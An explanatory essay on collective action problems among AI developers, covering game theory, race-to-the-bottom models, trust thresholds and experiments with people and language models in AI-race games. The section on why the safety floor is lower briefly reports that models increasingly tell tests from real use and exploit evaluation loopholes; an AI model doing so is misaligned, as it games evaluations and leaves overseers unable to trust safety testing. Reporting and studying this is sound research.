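# Collective action problems among AI developers and how general-purpose systems raise the stakes

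## What a collective action problem among AI developers is

A collective action problem arises when every member of a group would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Fishing crews who empty a shared lake are a familiar example. Companies that develop artificial intelligence may face the same problem. Careful testing takes time and money, and a less careful rival can use that time to reach the market first. Each company may therefore cut its own testing short, even if it would prefer that they all test carefully.

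Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out a framework for this worry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so their employer was among the companies whose incentives they described. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when profit-seeking firms would slow down in this way without a government forcing them.

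The companies in question are the frontier developers, those that build the most capable AI systems of their time. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and Meta and SpaceX compete with them. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind and release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

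Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has two well-known stories about cooperation. One is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual version, in which a prosecutor offers the same deal to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

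When the prisoner's dilemma is applied to two AI developers, staying silent corresponds to developing carefully, and confessing corresponds to cutting corners. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a developer would cut corners even if it were certain that its rival would not.

The stag hunt is a milder problem, which Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, takes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only together, but each can catch a hare alone, and a share of the deer is worth much more than a hare. No hunter gains by leaving if the others will stay. But a hunter who stays while his partner chases a hare goes home with nothing, so each hunter's best choice depends on what he expects the other to do. Skyrms also credits David Hume with seeing that numbers matter. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because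 each would have to trust all the rest. The frontier developers are few enough to look more like the two neighbours, at least for now.

The definition that Askell and colleagues use covers both stories. It loosens an older one, which the political theorist Jon Elster drew from Thomas Schelling, under which each person gains by not cooperating regardless of what others do. The looser version requires only that each person gains by not cooperating "given what we expect others will do", so hunters who distrust one another have a collective action problem even though none of them wants to cheat. Developers in a stag hunt need good grounds to believe that their rivals will be careful, while those in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes what they gain by cutting corners, such as a fine.

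Nobody has settled which description fits AI. The case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that premise, arguing that racing increases various risks, that its rewards may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race as well. If that is right, a developer that gives up safety for a lead is misjudging its own interest, and better information might do more good than penalties. Not every race is a problem, and one could even speed up the development of useful kinds of AI, as Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum point out in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 review from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. A race becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with everyone's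 interest in safety.

### What the developers would cooperate on

Askell and colleagues define responsible development as building an AI system whose risks most people would tolerate, given how severe the harm could be, and with enough evidence behind the risk estimates to satisfy them. By this definition, a company that skips its tests and happens to release a harmless system has not developed it responsibly. In practice, responsible development involves testing a system while building it, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. The risks include accidents, misuse, and "structural risks", which arise when a technology reshapes its surroundings, for example by causing widespread job losses.

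A developer cooperates when it maintains an acceptable level of responsible development, and defects when it falls below that level to gain speed. Askell and colleagues admit that this is a simplification. Responsibility comes in degrees, a company can fall short without meaning to, and rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept to an agreement. The vagueness of "acceptable" is a weakness, because no instrument measures what most people would tolerate, and two developers could each sincerely think that the other had defected.

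General-purpose systems raise the stakes most. They can do many kinds of task across many sectors, whereas a fraud detector does one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses much the same definition. Its examples range from language models that write text and computer code to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules and which researchers can adapt to related tasks. Generality alters the incentives in several ways. One immediate consequence is that nobody can test for everything people will do with such a system, because nobody can list all those uses in advance.

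### Why most products are reasonably safe

Market demand, liability law and regulation are the three ordinary sources of product safety. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous avoid it or pay less for it, and its maker loses reputation. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a public summary of the paper, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which nobody pays much for. Liability law lets injured people sue, which makes their injuries a cost for the company. Regulation sets a minimum standard and punishes companies that fall below it.

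Market demand works well only if both buyers and the company know how safe a product is. Liability law and regulation exist partly to make up for cases where they don't.

Drug makers are a good test of this account, since they also gain from getting to market quickly. In the talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Askell asked why, if competition makes AI developers cut corners, we don't see the same thing more often in other private markets. The 2019 paper's answer is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own safety failures. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and market demand together raise the "bottom" in any race to the bottom, so companies still compete but have to meet a minimum standard of safety. A drug maker that skipped its clinical trials would not reach pharmacies sooner, because regulators would refuse to approve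 the drug. A high standard can even help companies. OpenAI notes that airlines benefit commercially from governments being vigilant about safety.

Askell and colleagues call this only the most plausible explanation, and they do not test the alternatives. A big technical lead may not be the best strategy in such races, or some unidentified factor may make cutting corners unattractive, in which case it might protect AI as well. The comparison with drugs shows that a race for speed need not ruin safety, and it is a reason to examine how high the floor is for AI.

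### Why the floor is lower for AI

In 2019 Askell and colleagues thought each of the three sources was weaker for AI than for most products, mainly because AI safety is hard to measure. The buyer of a complex machine-learning model can't judge its safety any better than a passenger can judge the safety of aviation software. Buyers could wait and count the failures after release, but that is a poor plan if a failure might be irreversible. The developer may not know how safe the model is either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and have far too many possible inputs to test. An overconfident company can therefore spend too little on safety in good faith. Regulators who cannot measure the risk will tend to be too strict or too lax.

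Externalities are costs or benefits that fall on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. When a court buys software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, the defendant suffers from any bias in it. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that it may be difficult to hold any one company responsible. The largest harms escape liability because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A disaster ten times bigger than its assets costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it, so it has little financial reason to treat the larger one as worse.

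Regulation also lags behind AI development, because legislatures act slowly and good rules take detailed technical knowledge to write. Companies can move to countries with looser rules. If a single system ever delivered many years of progress at once, lawsuits and customer complaints would come too late to shape it.

Some of these gaps have narrowed as of 2026, but the measurement gap has not. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

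Outsiders now know more about what developers are doing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety disclosures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues consider these too recent to judge.

Liability has moved further. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026). It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The legal blog Inside Privacy lists AI and other software among the products it now covers, and psychological harm among the harms people can claim for. Member states must first write the directive into national law, and in June the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026)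 found that many were not making progress. In the United States, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI the same week in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

These are allegations so far. The negligence suits come from users and their families and concern harm to customers, which one would expect the law to address first. Bengio and colleagues still find it uncertain whether liability law suits general-purpose AI, since harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility. They also find that legislation takes years while the best systems improve from month to month. For instance, some rules apply only to models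 trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now make models more capable by using more computing power when the models run.

### When competition helps the public and when it harms it

A collective action problem between companies can benefit everyone else. In a price war, each firm cuts its prices to win customers, and all of them lose profit, though all would earn more if they kept prices up together. Customers benefit from the lower prices, and competition law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to keep prices high.

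In the case of pollution, each factory saves money by dumping its waste, which harms people who never bought its products. Askell and colleagues count this as a collective action problem between companies only if the outcome is bad for the companies too. If the factory owners were content with a filthy river, the pollution would be a problem for the public but not a collective action problem among the owners. Likewise, AI developers face a collective action problem only if safety falls below both what is best for society and what the developers themselves would prefer. Askell and colleagues believed that many developers would prefer more safety, and pointed to safety teams, published principles and the concerns of employees. This evidence is suggestive, though publishing principles takes little effort.

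Competition can also increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, much as they would cut prices too far in a price war. The supplier, which is in the same position as a frontier developer, may spend too little because it collects only part of the value its safety work creates. The model covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, but not catastrophes.

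Developers cooperate on safety, in OpenAI's words, "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". Car makers compete on price, comfort and speed, but they all fit brakes. Two AI developers could likewise agree to the same testing standard while competing to build the better model and win each other's customers. Such an agreement might still delay a product that people want, which is one reason competition law applies to how rivals cooperate.

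## How a race to be first cuts spending on safety

If several companies are building similar AI systems and each wants to finish as high as possible, one can improve its expected position by moving staff and computing power from safety testing to development. Its rivals can then expect to finish lower, but they can regain their positions by cutting their own testing. Once they have all done this, each is about as likely to win as before, but every system is more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. As with the distrustful hunters, suspicion of a rival can be enough to start it.

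Safety spending could fall very low, because companies might keep cutting it until winning is barely worth it, even counting the customers, data and talent that come with first place. A company could even build a system it thinks is worse than no system at all, because it expects a rival's to be worse still.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

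A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". For a company, e can simply be what it loses when someone else wins, with no hatred involved. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so dropping them all seldom changes who wins if µ is 10, but if µ is 0.5, a team that drops them all beats any fully careful rival.

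Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, even its own. Imagine that one team trims its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains ε × se/µ.
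- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its system is now more dangerous. That costs it ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a further cut equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity (e) = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions. If enmity stays at 1 but there are five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

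Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Merging projects would also reduce the number of teams. They think µ is harder to change because it depends mostly on the technology, though researchers could favour approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

### What the teams know about one another

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risks. The chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as µ is below en − e + 1.

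If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two teams matters. If the top team leads by Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, again up to 1. At that level, the second team has no reason to cut its own safety to catch up. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), as long as µ is below e.

Putting numbers into these formulas, and into the longer ones that apply at higher µ, gives the following chances of disaster.

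| Teams | µ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. When skill matters and enmity is high, it is also more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities (public knowledge) than to know only their own (private knowledge). A leader who can see a rival close behind will cut corners, and close races are common. With private knowledge, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. In the last row, however, where µ and enmity are both low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

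This would be awkward for anyone who hopes to make AI safer through openness, whatever developers disclose in practice. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that it depends on an assumption that Armstrong and colleagues made for simplicity, namely that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and give the state that is behind some chance of getting there first:

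P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

Here k is capability minus safety, as before, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and more than 99% when m is 50. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the limit as m goes to infinity.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When two rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drop their precautions. If luck plays a large part, dropping precautions gains little even in a close race, so openness does more good than harm. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when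 m is above 6. One part of the older finding still holds in their result, which is that teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

The Cold War provides examples of both effects. In the 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, however, started a race by showing everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

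Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when researchers know what they need to do, such as when a new technology is an iteration of an old one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and the project became much more of a race. If each new AI model is mostly a larger or better-trained version of the last, AI development may be closer to the bomb project of 1942, and the warning about openness would regain some of its force.

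Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions. Each side bears the full delay from its own precautions, but those precautions now remove only part of the risk. This version seems closer to AI development, where several companies release comparable systems.

A laggard's behavior depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report, from the same line of work, that a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

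### More competitors

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams nearly always make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and capabilities are private. With µ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good.

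Dziuda explains why this can be rational in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, though they could also disagree with each other about the risk. The critical number also affects policy. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few firms it can also make development safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety.

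Researchers now treat the basic effect as well known. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls underinvestment in safety through competition a "familiar" mechanism and focuses on how large it is. But the models' results agree partly because the models all assume that speed and safety compete for the same resources and that first place is worth a lot.

### Whether coming first pays

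A company that comes first can patent its inventions or keep them secret, and can make it hard for customers to leave. It can also secure hardware, data and researchers before they become scarce. But a company that comes later can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want, and wait until the rules are clear. Askell and colleagues cite Markides and Geroski (2004) and Querbes and Frenken (2017), who argue that the advantages of coming later often outweigh those of coming first. Askell and colleagues don't claim to know which advantages are greater in AI, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

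In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small prize for coming first amounts to a low e. In the two-team example, halving e was enough to restore full precautions. The evidence on late entrants is therefore compatible with the model, but it suggests that the danger may be smaller than in the model's worst cases. However, if companies all think that first place is decisive, they will race for it even if they are wrong.

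Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race ends when one team builds its AI, but AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues consider the case for a definite finish line speculative. They think companies would still face pressure to cut corners without one, provided that several are close together and leading brings at least a moderate advantage. They also note research by Breitmoser and others finding that perpetual races tend to turn into monopolies. A leader far ahead of its rivals has less reason to trade safety for speed. A race without an end also gives rivals time to respond to each other's choices, as they do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

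### How people and language models play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this by pairing participants online and having each run a company competing with the other's. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from then on.

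The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner, or both players in a tie, could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. If they always chose Unsafe, they could expect 61 points each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. The players therefore shared an interest in safety only in the two riskier versions.

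In the planned tests, players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied their rivals, including by making the switch from Safe to Unsafe that a race to the bottom depends on. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

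The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first moves. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after the planned tests had failed, so they call them exploratory and don't claim that one move caused the next. The game also includes no harm to bystanders, and its players were not executives accountable to investors.

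In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for its Claude Opus 5, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for three Google Gemini models.

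People and the models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. People used all eleven patterns the researchers identified, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. That model chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People mostly responded to their rival's last move, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that clearly did the same.

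Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. The theory suggests that these rates would rise steadily with the number of players, but neither model's did. However, adding players also changed the payoffs, so this is a poor test of the theory.

These figures don't reliably rank the models by safety. Telling a model that its company's boss liked taking risks, instead of avoiding them, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Some models may also have misunderstood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the game only 22% of the time.

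### The Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising is a more detailed simulation in which teams play the United States, China and large technology companies. They compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, teams commit to their actions before they know what the others have done. They can keep some of their research secret, and they can make treaties and break them. At the end, a dice roll determines whether the AI is safe, and the players' earlier work on safety affects the odds.

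Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 simulation games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict for a close race. Companies spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but then tended to ignore it until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

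In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, though many players knew the risks well. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources would not. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one bad roll was enough to make the outcome bad for everyone.

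Nobody delayed in 43 games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also ran the games, decided what players' actions achieved, and wrote the paper, and they had completed record forms for only 17 of the games. They acknowledge these biases. The game also stops after the final turn, so a team that deploys a dangerous system never faces the customers, courts and regulators that a real company would.

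## When it is rational to cooperate: the payoff condition and its five factors

A developer and its rival can each cooperate or defect, so there are four possible outcomes. Askell and colleagues use a letter for each outcome's value to the developer.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cooperates** | a | b |
| **Developer defects** | c | d |

These are the values the developer expects, after allowing for its attitude to risk. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, then cooperating is worth pa + (1 − p)b on average, and defecting is worth pc + (1 − p)d. It is therefore rational to cooperate when

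pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

The rival makes the same calculation with its own payoffs and estimate. The two have a collective action problem if neither finds it rational to cooperate, even though both prefer a to d.

The condition is easier to use in another form:

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b)

Here a − c is what the developer gains by cooperating with a careful rival instead of exploiting it, and d − b is what it loses by being careful when its rival isn't. In a stag hunt, both are positive. The developer should then cooperate if p is above a certain level, the trust threshold:

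p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

In a prisoner's dilemma, a − c is negative and d − b is positive, so the condition fails at every value of p.

Suppose that a = 10, b = −4, c = 12 and d = 2. If both developers switched from defecting to cooperating, each would gain 8 points. But a developer that is certain its rival will be careful gets 12 by defecting and only 10 by cooperating. If it is certain that its rival will cut corners, it gets 2 by defecting and −4 by cooperating, so no level of trust in its rival makes cooperating rational.

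Now suppose c falls to 8, perhaps because customers start to avoid careless developers. The threshold becomes 6/(2 + 6), or 0.75. Changing b or d can lower it further.

| | a | b | c | d | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | −4 | 12 | 2 | No level of trust is enough |
| c falls to 8 | 10 | −4 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
| c falls to 8 and b rises to 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
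| c falls to 8 and d falls to −2 | 10 | −4 | 8 | −2 | 0.5 |

The last two rows have the same threshold, but if both developers defect, they each get 2 points in one row and lose 2 in the other.

### The five factors

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more attractive, one for each term in the condition:

- **High trust** is a higher p. The developer is more confident that its rival will cooperate.
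- **Shared upside** is a higher a. The developer expects more from a world in which both are careful.
- **Low exposure** is a higher b. Being the only careful developer costs less.
- **Low advantage** is a lower c. Cutting corners against a careful rival brings less.
- **Shared downside** is a lower d. The developer expects a worse result if both cut corners.

A close race raises c, because saving a little time can change who comes first. It also lowers p, since each developer knows its rival is tempted to defect too. A large prize for winning raises c and lowers b. Enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues use the term, lowers b as well, because it makes losing to a defector worse.

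The ordinary sources of product safety usually change two payoffs. A fine for carelessness lowers both c and d, since a developer pays it whatever its rival does. In the starting example, a fine of 4 points would reduce c to 8 and d to −2, bringing the threshold to 0.5. If customers instead paid careful developers a premium worth 4 points, a would rise to 14 and b to 0, again giving a threshold of 0.5. A fine of more than 6 points would make cooperation the better choice even against a rival certain to defect.

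Developers have a reason to pay for such changes themselves. Askell and colleagues call the extra value from cooperation the "cooperation surplus", and argue that companies should be willing to invest in anything that makes them likely enough to gain it. In the example, the surplus is 8 points for each developer, so an arrangement that raised the chance of moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation by 25 percentage points would be worth up to 2 points to each.

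### Whether people follow the threshold

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) tested how well the threshold predicts what people do. In their main experiment, 70 students played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Two cooperators always got 90 points each, and two defectors always got 60 each. The other two payoffs varied, giving thresholds from 0.24 to 0.91.

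In the last round, 97% of students cooperated in the game with the lowest threshold and 9% in the game with the highest. Between these extremes, cooperation did not always fall as the threshold rose. Half the students cooperated in a game with a threshold of 0.8, but only 40% did in one with a threshold of 0.47. A lone cooperator got 40 points in the 0.8 game and 20 in the 0.47 game, so low exposure may have mattered more than the formula implies. Across all the games, a change in d − b affected choices nearly twice as much as an equal change in a − c. The students may have particularly disliked being let down, or they may have expected it.

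Groups facing identical payoffs also cooperated at different rates. In one game with a threshold of 0.43, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that people who played only one game at a time cooperated much more often, sometimes at high rates even when the threshold was above one half. In data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants, cooperation rose as the threshold fell, but it varied a lot between games.

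This suggests that changing the payoffs will usually help AI developers cooperate, but that a calculation putting p above p* isn't enough reason to expect cooperation. The participants also played for modest sums, and they knew the exact payoffs, which developers don't.

### More than two developers

Trust becomes harder to sustain as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are five developers and one defector is enough to spoil cooperation for the others. If each of a developer's four rivals will cooperate with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the chance that all four cooperate is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. That is enough if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.75. To reach 0.75, the developer would need to be about 93% sure of each rival. With ten developers and the same 90% confidence in each, the chance that all the others cooperate is only 39%.

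This calculation illustrates Hume's point about the meadow, but it assumes that a single defection removes the benefit of cooperating and that the rivals decide independently. If cooperation is still worthwhile when one of the four rivals defects, the relevant probability rises from 0.66 to 0.95. A laggard that cuts corners might be tolerable, but a close competitor that does so might not. If all the rivals would follow the same signal, such as a new law or an announcement by the leading company, the chance that they all cooperate could be close to 0.9.

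Some evidence supports pessimism about groups that depend on every member. In the "minimum effort" game, the result depends on whoever makes the least effort, and Dal Bó and colleagues note that people tend to settle quickly on the minimum.

With many developers, whether it is rational to cooperate also depends on how the payoffs change as more of them cooperate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) analyzes this for groups of identical players who would all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. In such groups, universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium if and only if each player does better by defecting, however many others cooperate. If a developer would do at least as well by cooperating when some particular number of rivals cooperate, then at least one outcome with partial or full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

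Developers' payoffs differ, however, and one developer whose payoffs always favor defection can be enough to prevent cooperation. Dasdan gives an example with two players. For the first, a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1, so it would cooperate if it were more than 50% sure that the other would too. The second has the same payoffs except that c = 4, so it will always defect. The first player knows this and defects too, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

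Something similar could happen if AI developers disagree about risk. A company that thinks its system is harmless expects to lose little by cutting corners, which raises its c. Askell and colleagues point out that more cautious companies will then have less reason to expect it to cooperate. They will also fear more harm if it gets ahead of them.

### Spirals of trust and distrust

Trust and payoffs affect each other. If a developer has more to gain from cooperating, its rival has more reason to expect it to cooperate, which makes cooperation more attractive to the rival. Askell and colleagues describe how this can lead to virtuous and vicious cycles.

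Suppose two developers each have a threshold of 75%, and each thinks the other is 80% likely to cooperate, so both should cooperate. Then one hears that its rival has cut its testing team, and lowers its estimate to 70%. It should now defect, even if the rumour is false. If the rival learns of this change, it should expect defection and defect as well.

*Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* (Jansson and Eriksson, 2015) reports that beliefs about trust can have large effects on cooperation. Students in Stockholm played stag hunts in which two cooperators earned 150 kronor each, a defector earned 100 whatever the other player did, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. Cooperating therefore had the higher expected payoff only if the partner's probability of cooperating was above two thirds. A questionnaire was used to label each of the 234 students a "high truster"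 or a "low truster". Students cooperated 58% of the time with partners they knew to be high trusters, and 31% of the time with partners they knew to be low trusters.

In a second experiment, with 104 students, Jansson and Eriksson assigned the labels at random and told the students so. The gap grew to 67% against 27%. A student's own label also mattered when the partner knew it. Students cooperated 59% of the time when labeled "high trusters" and 25% when labeled "low trusters", even though the same students played under both labels. They apparently expected their partners to act on the label and adjusted accordingly. In the first experiment, students' measured tendency to trust people made little difference when they didn't know that their partner had been told about it.

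Before anyone in the second experiment had a label, 56% cooperated. Being paired with a "low truster" therefore seems to have reduced cooperation more than being paired with a "high truster" increased it, though the unlabelled game always came first. If companies react the same way, even an unfounded reputation for distrust could be damaging. But the students had nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. If a developer profits most by defecting while its rival is careful, being trusted may just put it in a better position to cheat.

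This is one reason the way people talk about AI companies matters. Askell and colleagues often assume that companies care only about profit, to see how bad things could get. They don't find this assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They also advise against needlessly adversarial rhetoric about AI development.

Public statements of support for cooperation may have the opposite effect. After Amodei called for pacing the frontier, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each statement gives the other companies some reason to raise their estimates of p, but the evidence is weak because a company that planned to defect could say the same thing.

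Askell and colleagues, citing the political scientist Robert Axelrod, write that some forgiveness can also help when developers interact repeatedly. A developer that overlooks an occasional lapse is less likely to start a vicious cycle over a mistake or misunderstanding, and it can help both sides end a cycle that has already begun.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

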